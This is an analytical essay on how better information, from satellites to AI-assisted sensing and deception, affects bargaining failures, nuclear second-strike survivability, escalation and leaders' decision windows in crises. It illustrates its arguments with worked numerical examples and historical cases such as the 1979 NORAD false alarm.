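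An enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that the enemy is strong. A government that takes this into account should keep lowering its estimate of its own chances while the other side refuses to back down, until a deal becomes possible. Fey and Ramsay explain that if two countries know they are about to fight and have a hotline, at least one will want to call with an offer that the other accepts. They proved that this result holds even if governments make some common mistakes, such as ignoring bad news. It can fail if the two governments start from different beliefs that no private information explains.

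Fey and Ramsay also assumed that a war needs two willing sides, so that either can choose a settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected in 2011 that this lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their model, B makes a single offer without knowing whether A is strong or weak. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. If A is strong, it accepts nothing below 0.6, but if it is weak, it will take 0.3. B can guarantee peace by offering 0.6, or it can offer 0.3 and risk a war. The low offer is better for B on average if B thinks the chance that A is strong is below 60 per cent. War then breaks out whenever A is strong, which means both sides were optimistic.

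Fey and Ramsay objected that in models of this kind, B learns that A is strong once A refuses the low offer and would like to offer more, but the rules don't let it. Whether real governments are stuck in the same way depends on how much time they have. An ultimatum that expires in 48 hours, like Austria-Hungary's in 1914, comes close to a single offer. Fey and Ramsay have the stronger argument about optimism alone, but in both models B's ignorance of A's strength causes the war. If B knew that A was strong, it would offer 0.6 and avoid the war.

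The accuracy of B's information about A matters. Suppose B acquires a system that estimates A's strength correctly four times out of five, whether A is strong or weak. The risk of war in Slantchev and Tarar's model then depends on what B believed beforehand.

| B's initial belief that A is strong | Risk of war without the system | Risk with a system that is right four times in five | Risk with a perfect system |
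|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 10 per cent | None |
| 65 per cent | None | 13 per cent | None |

In the first row, B had been gambling on a low offer, and the system usually warns it when that would be a mistake. In the second row, B was worried enough to offer 0.6 every time without the system. With the system, B offers 0.3 whenever the reading is "weak", and in 13 cases out of 100 the reading is wrong and A fights. B still does better on average, so it would want the system despite the new risk of war. Only a nearly perfect reading is safe in both rows, which is a reason to be wary of general claims that more information means more peace.

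### What satellites changed

The best statistical evidence for those claims comes from reconnaissance satellites. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared records of which countries had them with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. They reported in a 2021 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, that countries with these satellites were less likely to be attacked in major disputes, even after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

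They attribute the effect to the openness of satellite spying. A satellite keeps working after the enemy knows about it, while a human spy becomes useless. An attacker who knows he is being watched can't count on surprise, and the watcher has less reason to strike first because he has less to fear from a surprise attack.

This also explains why satellites might calm a dispute even though they also help an attacker. An advantage tends to produce concessions when the other side knows about it, but it can lead to war when it is hidden. Take the earlier case, in which A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. If A secretly gains a further 0.2, the estimates become 0.8 and 0.5, and no deal is possible. If B knows about the gain, its estimate rises to 0.7, and the two sides can still settle, though A now gets a share between 0.7 and 0.8.

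The study has limits. Few countries had reconnaissance satellites during most of the period, and several of those that did also had nuclear weapons, which Early and Gartzke do not list among their controls. Their measure of national power would only partly account for those weapons. The finding also concerns which countries get attacked, and satellites that protect a country do not necessarily make it peaceful. For example, the United States had the best satellites in the world when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

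Commercial imagery, which anybody can buy, became widely available only around 2000. In January 2022, Early and Gartzke reported on the political science site Good Authority that their limited test had found some evidence that it also reduces the risk of attack. Ten years is a short period for measuring something as rare as a large invasion.

Historians of the Cold War emphasize different uses of satellites. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that had marked the conflict's early years. Aaron Bateman, using newly declassified documents, found that American satellites were also part of a plan to gain a military edge over the Soviet Union, according to the Elliott School of International Affairs' *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024). Both accounts can be true, since the same photographs can serve both purposes.

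### Forces and intentions

When Early and Gartzke wrote for Good Authority, Russia was massing troops on Ukraine's border, and anyone online could see the pictures. They thought Vladimir Putin might hesitate because, without surprise, Russia would need a large force. They also wrote that satellites show what a government is doing but not why. Russia invaded a few weeks later.

Writing for 360info after the invasion, they noted that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as cameras do not stop every burglar. Putin had made no attempt to hide the build-up, which he used to press demands on NATO, and many observers thought he was bluffing. One war cannot refute a statistical tendency, but this one shows what information was missing. Governments could count the tanks from photographs, but not learn whether Putin was willing to use them or how hard Ukrainians would fight. Within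 weeks, Russian columns were stuck on the roads to Kyiv.

Fearon showed that this kind of uncertainty can cause a war on its own, even when both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose they agree that each has a 0.5 chance of winning, but A does not know whether a war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3 of the province's value. B would give up 0.6 of the province in the first case and 0.8 in the second. If A thinks the higher cost is more likely, and its own cost is 0.1, it does better on average by demanding 0.8 and risking a war. Better counts of B's army would not remove that risk, because the two sides already agree on the odds.

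Some scholars hope AI can help here. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who study trust between states, make this case in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs edited by Toni Erskine. They want leaders to show "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that an enemy is acting out of fear, and recognising that their own actions may have caused that fear. Software could search historical and current data for patterns that analysts miss, and so suggest that an enemy is afraid when an angry adviser sees aggression. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a summary for journalists, part of the attraction is that the software is unemotional.

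Wheeler and Holmes tried out the idea in thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared was cover for a real attack. The software might have given Kennedy useful advice as he weighed Khrushchev's two letters, but a thought experiment about a crisis whose ending everyone knows is weak evidence that it would have been right. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying on the software too much could replace the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

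Fearon's argument raises another difficulty. If a government knows its enemy uses software to judge its intentions, it has a reason to tailor its messages and troop movements to the software, which gives it another way to bluff.

Other contributors to Erskine's collection are more cautious. Luba Zatsepina expects competition over AI in nuclear command to make decisions less predictable. Benjamin Zala wants governments to limit what they do with AI-assisted warning data, but he also describes how software that spots anomalies could make a government more confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, which would give it less reason to fire early in a crisis. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, urges the American military to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, while warning against reducing human involvement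 in launch decisions.

### When the rival's software is the secret

Fey and Ramsay's result depends on both governments starting from the same beliefs, and AI may make those beliefs diverge. Two armed forces that train different models on different secret data in effect build different starting beliefs into their software. Each may then interpret the same satellite image as favorable to itself. Sharing the data would help, but it would also reveal each side's sources. Even people with identical information disagree; the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner has noted that sports commentators all see the same statistics and still predict different winners.

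AI also adds a new uncertainty about an enemy's strength. An analyst can count an enemy's launchers from space but can't see how well the software behind them works, much as Russian officers could not see how much ten years of reform had improved the Japanese army. The software's owner may not know either until it is used in a war. And a state can claim that its software is excellent whether or not it is, so the enemy has no reason to believe the claim.

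Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington tested how this uncertainty affects decisions in a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the two tabletop exercises they ran in early 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised Green State, whose ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

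The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups that differed only in whether they were told how advanced Purple's AI was. Without the players' knowledge, Purple followed a script that escalated from a standoff to limited missile strikes on Orange, and then to large conventional attacks that also hit Green's airfields, early-warning radars and intelligence satellites.

In the first round the players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in the kinds of option they chose, how forceful those options were, which parts of Purple's command network they later attacked, or how they rated the danger of nuclear escalation. Jensen and his colleagues take these results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

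The two groups differed significantly in the third round. Players who knew what Purple's AI could do mostly chose limited strikes that left a way out. Uninformed players hit harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and said they were escalating to de-escalate. There were signs of a similar difference in the first round, when about 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices were of middling force, meant partly to test Purple, compared with 36 per cent of the informed group's.

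That fits Fearon's account, in which a government that cannot learn its rival's strength by asking may act to find out. But with 29 players, only a large difference between the groups would have reached significance, so the other, non-significant results are weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Because the experiment made several comparisons, one could also have come out significant by chance. The experiment did not include a rival without AI, and the players did not use AI themselves, so it measured the effect of not knowing about a rival's AI rather than the effect of having AI.

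Some players also raised a worry that the bargaining model leaves out. They feared that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving its leaders worse advice. Cutting off an enemy's information is normally good tactics, but it can also keep the enemy's leaders from learning what would have persuaded them to stop.

### When both sides know everything

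Fearon's other main explanation of war does not require ignorance. Suppose the province yields an income of 1 every year and both governments value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so that holding the province for ever is worth 10. A would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war today, but a new weapon will raise this to 0.8 from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 6, which is 70 per cent of 10 minus a war cost of 1.

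If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole income, worth 1. From next year A will be strong enough to demand 90 per cent, and B will accept because fighting would be no better. B's remaining tenth is worth 0.9 in today's terms, so waiting is worth 1.9 in all. B attacks because fighting now is worth more than that. A would willingly promise to take less next year to avoid a war this year, but nobody can make A keep the promise. Fearon called this a commitment problem. It can lead B to attack even if B does not fear being attacked, because B fears the peace it would have to accept later.

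Better intelligence cannot remove this motive and can strengthen it. A government that is unsure whether its rival's new AI will work has a reason to wait, but learning that it will work gives that government a reason to act before it does. Sensors can still help if the promise covers something visible, such as a limit on missile launchers, though software is much harder to inspect. A's promise is more credible if B can detect cheating while B is still strong enough to respond.

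The same problem arises when striking first gives a large enough advantage. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. The advantage of moving first, 0.25, is greater than the combined cost of the war, 0.2, so under any division of the province, at least one side would gain by launching a surprise attack.

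Fearon doubted that governments often face such an extreme case, and he found no leader reasoning that way even in July 1914. A smaller first-move advantage can still make war more likely by shrinking the bargaining range. If moving first is worth 0.15, the range is only 0.05 wide, so a slight misjudgement of the enemy can lead a government to propose terms outside it.

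## How better information can make a conflict harder to contain

Better information can make a conflict harder to contain by removing uncertainty that had been holding leaders back. The advantage of striking first depends on how much the attacker can find and destroy, and sensors that correct a government's estimate of its rival can also make the rival's weapons easier to hit. They can expose acts that leaders on both sides would rather overlook, and they can make a small war look safe enough to start.

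### Weapons that nobody can find

A state's nuclear weapons deter an attack if enough of them would survive to make the attacker regret it. Strategists call the surviving weapons a second-strike force, and they call an attack on an enemy's weapons rather than its cities a counterforce strike. Governments protect their weapons by owning many of them, putting them in concrete silos, or hiding them on submarines and trucks that keep moving.

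Suppose a state has 100 missile launchers on trucks. An attacker has probability d of finding each one and probability 0.9 of destroying any it finds. On average, 100 × (1 − 0.9d) launchers survive. The table also covers a state with only ten launchers.

| Chance of finding each launcher (d) | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none out of ten survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 1 in 2,900 |
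| 0.8 | 28 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.95 | 14 or 15 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 3 |

A state with 100 launchers can still threaten terrible retaliation when an attacker finds 95 per cent of them, because each surviving launcher could destroy a city and the chance that none survives is about one in six million. For a state with ten launchers, the same sensors turn a hopeless attack into one that a reckless enemy might consider. Firing two weapons at each launcher it finds does little for an attacker with poor sensors. At d = 0.5, about 50 of the 100 launchers survive because the attacker never found them.

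The calculation assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. But camouflage that hides one truck from the attacker's software will probably hide all of them. Complete success and complete failure are then both more likely than the table shows, and the attacker cannot tell beforehand which he will get.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that technology is making nuclear forces steadily more vulnerable. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and they put the chance in 2017 at about 90 per cent. Because hardened silos protect missiles so much less than they did, a state's safety depends more on concealing its forces.

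Lieber and Press accept that mobile missiles are still very hard to find, and that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's in 1991. But they think radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing are eroding the protection that mobility provides too. They therefore warn against further cuts in nuclear arsenals, because smaller arsenals would give an attacker fewer targets. They also think counterforce weapons might discourage a rival from starting or escalating a conventional war.

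Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for including American missile submarines in this argument. Others, whom NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes as optimists, accept that some arsenals are vulnerable but hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of destroying all ten of an enemy's launchers has a four-in-five chance of losing at least one city. Few leaders would accept that risk in peacetime, but one who already expects to be attacked might.

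### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that both want peace can end up fighting. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave. But the man may shoot because he fears that the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he has guessed that the man is afraid. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

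Suppose a government would lose 100 if its enemy struck first, 60 if it struck first itself, and nothing if there were peace. If it thinks there is a chance q that the enemy is about to strike, its average loss from waiting is 100q, so striking first is better only if q is above 0.6. If both sides then get better sensors, whoever strikes first can destroy more of the other's weapons and lose only 30, so each side will strike if q is above 0.3. Each also has reason to raise its estimate of q, because it knows the other is now quicker to strike. A false rumour that neither side would have acted on before can now start a war.

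Sensors can make a conflict harder to contain even if they do not work, provided the weaker side believes they might. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study of surveillance in nuclear crises by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, uses North Korea as an example. If its leaders suspected that the United States could track and destroy their mobile missiles, they might treat any American surveillance aircraft as a threat to those missiles, whatever its mission. They would then feel pressure to use the missiles before losing them. Hersman and colleagues think openness is calming between great powers whose forces would both survive an attack, and they expect the danger where one side is much weaker.

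AI might undermine crisis stability even if it only modestly improved the use of data about enemy missiles, according to a RAND report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

Fear of losing its nuclear forces also affects how a government prepares. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) expects states that trust their second-strike forces to avoid risky uses of AI in nuclear command, because they have little to gain. A state that doubts its forces would survive has more reason to prepare to launch on warning or to give lower commanders advance authority to fire. So one country's better sensors can make another doubt its forces would survive and give up delays that would have protected both. Horowitz admits that nobody yet has the evidence to test such claims.

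### Whether AI helps the seeker or the hider

Many forecasts assume that AI mainly helps the side that is searching. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could find every mobile launcher and make the oceans "transparent". In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn that new technologies together could allow constant tracking of submarines, bombers and launchers.

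Edward Geist, who helped write the RAND report, has become the best-known critic of this assumption. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe how one program can learn to produce fake images while another learns to detect them, until the fakes are very good. An army could use the same method to imitate the radar or radio signals of its own launchers. It can study its own forces as closely as it likes, so it knows exactly what to imitate, while the enemy has to learn from scattered and possibly false data. Geist and Blumenthal call such automated deception planners "fog of war machines".

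Decoys can undo a large improvement in sensing. Suppose the state with 100 launchers adds 300 convincing fakes, and the attacker finds all 400 objects but has only 200 weapons. Half the real launchers escape attack and a tenth of the others survive it, which leaves 55, the same number as when there were no decoys and the attacker found only half the launchers.

Geist developed the argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), and Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar, gave the two main reasons for it in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). One is that data may be false. To ignore false reports, a headquarters needs a theory of which reports are false, and it cannot get that theory from more data of the same uncertain quality.

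The other reason comes from computer science. Every new report has to fit with all the others, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Ten radar signals can match ten trucks in about 3.6 million ways, and an eleventh signal and truck raise this to about 40 million. Software can find the best match for a single moment without trying every combination, but the problem gets much harder when many sensors report over many hours. Lin points out that this argument concerns the worst cases, which a real commander may never meet, and that a rough answer is often good enough. For example, an attacker may only need to know which valley a launcher is in.

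Lin gives more weight to how the hider will respond. Governments answered missile defences with multiple warheads and radar with chaff and jamming, and they would be unlikely to let their deterrent become visible without responding. They can also test countermeasures against their own forces, which the attacker cannot do. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops already learn to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. A RAND team also recommends deception to the American military as one of the better uses of AI (Burdette, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*).

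Deception may protect a second-strike force without making anyone feel safe. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", in which neither side can judge the balance of forces and each suspects the other of faking its gestures of openness. Hiding a force also takes skill and money. China can probably afford to stay ahead of American sensors, but a poorer state with ten launchers, which has the most to fear, may not be able to.

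### Submarines and launchers

Submarines have so far been the safest place for nuclear weapons. Graham and Singer describe a large Chinese programme to build a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, to track American and allied submarines across the western Pacific. Submarines are difficult to track at sea, and have become so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes that the range at which one submarine can hear another appears to be shrinking despite better sonar. Software that picks out fainter sounds also produces more false alarms, and ocean noise keeps changing.

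Stefanick adds that new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home, where they protect a country's own submarines, than across an ocean that a rival patrols. Russian and Chinese missile submarines, which are noisier than American ones, already keep to defended waters close to their coasts. In 1985 the American navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific to hunt them, but by 2022 it had only 50 in total. The newest study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined the most commonly mentioned technologies and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection. Sanchez considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

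Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines, and the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began in February 2026 gives recent evidence of how easily they can be found. In March, Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about 60 per cent of an estimated 470 Iranian launchers. After more than a month of bombing, American intelligence estimated that about half were still intact, according to *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*. Sources told reporters, in a story carried by the American television station KQ2, that crews had some success in firing and then driving away. In the launcher arithmetic, destroying half means finding about 56 per cent. The attackers needed weeks to do that, while a strike meant to disarm a nuclear state would have to find its launchers almost at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger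 Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the strike would also have to deal with the submarines and prevent a launch on warning in the same few minutes.

Later estimates were even less encouraging for the attackers. In May, American intelligence estimated that Iran had kept about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and regained control of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. Some launchers had probably been buried under rubble, and Israel and the United States may have counted these differently. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported that Iran had up to 2,500 missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had given roughly the same figure for Iran's prewar stock of ballistic missiles. Iran may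 have rebuilt its stock, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

This is good evidence that modern sensing does not make mobile missiles easy to destroy, but weaker evidence about nuclear forces. Many Iranian launchers survived in tunnels, which protected them as well as hiding them, and an attacker using nuclear weapons would have hit the tunnels much harder. It is also uncertain whether a frightened government would be relieved that half the launchers survived or alarmed that half did not.

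### Acts that both sides can overlook

Ambiguity can restrain a conflict even when both governments know the facts. From November 1950, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over North Korea. They flew jets with Chinese or North Korean markings, and their commanders kept them away from the sea and the front line, where the Americans might have captured a pilot who bailed out. American intelligence soon knew, partly because pilots were speaking Russian on the radio, but the American government did not tell the public.

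The political scientist Austin Carson used this case in *Secret Wars* (2018) to explain why enemies sometimes help to keep each other's secrets. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen, President Truman would have faced strong demands to strike Soviet bases. Secrecy let him ignore the intervention. By hiding the pilots, Moscow also showed that it wanted to keep the war limited, and Washington showed the same by staying silent.

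Carson's evidence shows that American officials knew about the Soviet pilots and kept quiet, partly because they feared a wider war. Nobody can show that exposure would have caused one. Carson also has to weigh the benefits of secrecy against a drawback, which is that Stalin might not have sent the pilots at all if he had been unable to hide them. In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea, and Moscow's denials confused the response until the operation was nearly complete. Ambiguity can prevent an act from escalating, but it can also make the act low-risk enough to attempt.

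The airstrike near Balakot is a more recent case. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. On 26 February Indian jets entered Pakistani airspace and bombed what India called a militant training camp. India said the strike killed a very large number of militants. Pakistan said the bombs fell among trees and killed nobody. These conflicting accounts let India say it had punished the attack and let Pakistan say it had little to avenge.

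Pakistan retaliated anyway. The next day its aircraft bombed open ground on the Indian side, and it said they had missed on purpose. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, whom it returned on 1 March. India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, which Pakistan denied. Both governments could tell their voters they had come out ahead, and the fighting stopped there. The disputed results probably made a small retaliation easier to accept, though they did not prevent one.

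Commercial satellites weaken this kind of ambiguity because anyone can buy the pictures. Within about a week of the strike, independent analysts published images showing the buildings at the site still standing. Indian officials rejected the implication that the bombs had missed, and some argued that they had gone through the roofs and exploded inside. The government won an election that spring. The pictures came too late to affect the fighting, and many people did not believe them. But images of 300 bodies in a ruined camp on 26 February would have been much harder for Pakistan to dismiss.

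When India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, commercial images showed damage at Pakistani air bases, but most of them appeared after the ceasefire of 10 May. Neither episode therefore shows what happens when convincing pictures reach the public while leaders are still deciding. Software that finds bomb damage automatically will shorten the delay. The same technology may also restore some deniability, because a government embarrassed by a real picture can claim it is AI-generated.

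Leaders can also excuse an act as an accident, as Prince Albert did when he hoped that Captain Wilkes had misunderstood his orders. This excuse may work less well when a machine makes the mistake. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research in which national security experts were less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, than after an error by an AI-directed system. This seems to be partly because they wanted to punish the rival for letting a machine decide to kill.

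In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord used historical crises to argue that openness often makes a crisis worse. Journalists report threats more eagerly than conciliatory hints. A foreign government following an open society's debates can mistake a loud faction's views for official policy. Publicity also makes it harder for diplomats to explore a compromise in private.

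The *Trent* affair illustrates Finel and Lord's warning. In December 1861 the House of Representatives publicly voted to thank Wilkes, while Seward sent London a private assurance about him. A working transatlantic cable would have brought British newspaper readers news of the vote but not of the assurance. Finel and Lord were writing about public debate, not satellite images of launchers. Their warning applies most directly to software that scans foreign news and speeches for signs of intent, because a program that counts threats will find many in any democracy.

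### The risk that nobody controls

Uncertainty also discourages governments from starting small wars that might grow. Schelling argued that a nuclear-armed government can't convincingly threaten to destroy itself over a minor dispute. It can convincingly threaten to do something that might get out of hand, such as sending troops into a disputed city, because it does not have to choose the disaster. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to two climbers roped together on sloping ground with poor footing, near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but either can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

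Reducing the chance that a war turns nuclear could make governments more willing to start one. Suppose a government would gain 1 from seizing some territory and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If it believes that any war has a 2 per cent chance of becoming nuclear, its expected loss is 2, so it leaves the territory alone. If better sensors and communications cut the risk to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the government attacks. Fighting one such war a year for ten years would bring the total risk of nuclear war to about 5 per cent, compared with zero if it had started none. If the true risk had stayed at 2 per cent and leaders only believed it had fallen, the total would be about 18 per cent.

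In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, argues that leaders underestimate accidental risk because they overrate their own power to control events and imagine the enemy as more disciplined than it is. He expects AI to make crises more subject to chance, through speed, hacking and disinformation, even as its apparent precision makes leaders feel more in control. Johnson acknowledges that his argument, like much of Schelling's, is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence on nuclear escalation.

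The nearest evidence concerns nuclear weapons. The political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that if both sides are sure neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight small wars. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. The usual example is the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight full-scale wars but more likely to use force at lower levels. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller revisited the question in 2015 with methods better suited to rare events and found neither effect significant.

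So the record does not settle whether making wars safer makes them more frequent, and it contains almost no evidence about wars that feel safe because leaders have good information. The argument that safety encourages war also faces a strong objection in principle. A government that could keep its wars small would do less harm, and nobody would choose to keep nuclear forces accident-prone to deter reckless leaders. The argument is more persuasive as a warning to leaders who trust their screens too much. Hersman and colleagues give a practical reason for that warning. Snyder's paradox depended on conventional and nuclear forces being separate, and the same satellites and networks now often serve both.

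### Sensors that have to intrude

That overlap means that gathering information can itself escalate a crisis. Hersman and colleagues studied situational awareness, a government's knowledge of what is happening during a crisis, and paid particular attention to sensors that must enter an opponent's territory or computers to work. States have long tolerated radar satellites passing overhead in space, but a stealthy drone has to cross a border, and a program that copies files from a command network has to break in first.

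A country under surveillance cannot easily tell whether an intruder is there to spy or to attack. Armed and unarmed drones often look alike. Hackers use much the same techniques to spy on a network as to prepare an attack on it, so the only difference may be what they intend to do next. Surveillance done for defensive reasons can also reveal a chance to strike, and a government that notices a drone may assume that its opponent will take that chance.

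Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, saying that it had entered Iranian airspace, which American officials denied. The United States reportedly prepared strikes on Iranian military sites, but President Trump called them off at the last minute. He said afterwards that the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Because no crew is at risk, a government sends a drone where it would not send a pilot, and its opponent is more willing to shoot it down. But Trump's explanation suggests that the absence of a crew also makes it easier to stop after a drone is lost. Wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with military officers are consistent with this, as players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

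Sensors that warn of a nuclear attack can make a conventional war harder to contain. The United States uses the same satellites to detect both conventional and nuclear missile launches. Some Chinese experts have argued that China should consider attacking these satellites in a conventional war so that its missiles could reach regional targets. Washington might mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Even a stationary sensor outside a country's borders can cause a dispute. China objected to an American missile-defence radar in South Korea, apparently because it feared that the radar could also gather data on Chinese missile tests.

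Hersman and colleagues think that monitoring nuclear forces could be highly stabilising if it confirmed that nobody was preparing to attack. They do not call for less monitoring, but think governments should consider carefully when to do it openly. An opponent that already knows about a sensor has less reason to be startled by it, as with the reconnaissance satellites that Early and Gartzke studied, but it can also better judge when to hide its launchers.

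## What happens when both sides react at machine speed

A government that spots a drone over its border usually has hours to decide what to do, but one that detects a missile has minutes. Systems operate at machine speed when they detect, recommend or respond faster than a person can review each step. This could give leaders more time to decide, or it could use up the time they have.

### The decision window

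A leader's decision window is the weapon's flight time minus the time needed to detect it, assess it and send an order. Suppose an intercontinental missile arrives in 30 minutes, officers need 8 minutes to detect and assess it, and an order takes 4 minutes to reach the crews. The leader then has 30 − 8 − 4 = 18 minutes to decide. If software cuts detection and assessment to 3 minutes, the window grows to 23. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes, which leaves only 8 even with the faster software.

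| Flight time (minutes) | Detection and assessment | Sending the order | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The software saves five minutes in both cases, but those minutes matter far more when the missile is close. A leader with three minutes can do little more than accept or reject what the staff reports. The case for automation is therefore strongest when people have the least time to check its output.

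Leaders do not necessarily use the extra time to think. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, American radars of the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. In the late 1970s, American war plans added an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, argued that this weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really happening. The option would have been much harder to carry out with 15 minutes' warning, so some of the time gained from satellites probably went into making a faster launch possible.

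Michael Horowitz sees the same two possibilities for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Software that recognises a launch sooner could give a leader more time to deliberate. But armed forces also want AI so that they can act before an enemy has time to respond. Fear of losing a conventional war within hours could push a government towards launching on warning or towards pre-delegation, which means authorising a lower commander or a system in advance to use force under set conditions. If one side uses the minutes it saves to attack sooner, the other side has less time to respond.

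Automation can also make waiting safer. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. If nuclear weapons exploded and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the missile force. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, since killing him would not prevent retaliation. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter relied on so few people and so much automation. Accounts differ on whether it was ever fully in service.

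### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Several false alarms show how people used windows of this length. On 3 October 1979 an American radar misidentified a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military adviser, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said afterwards that it had made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

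Five weeks later, on 9 November, a full-scale Soviet attack appeared on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. It looked exactly like the attack officers had trained for, as Wright (2015) recounts in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard.

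No sensor had detected a missile. Test software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow fed its data into the live displays, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Officers called the radar sites, which had detected nothing. The alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Wright adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, so officers were sceptical from the start.

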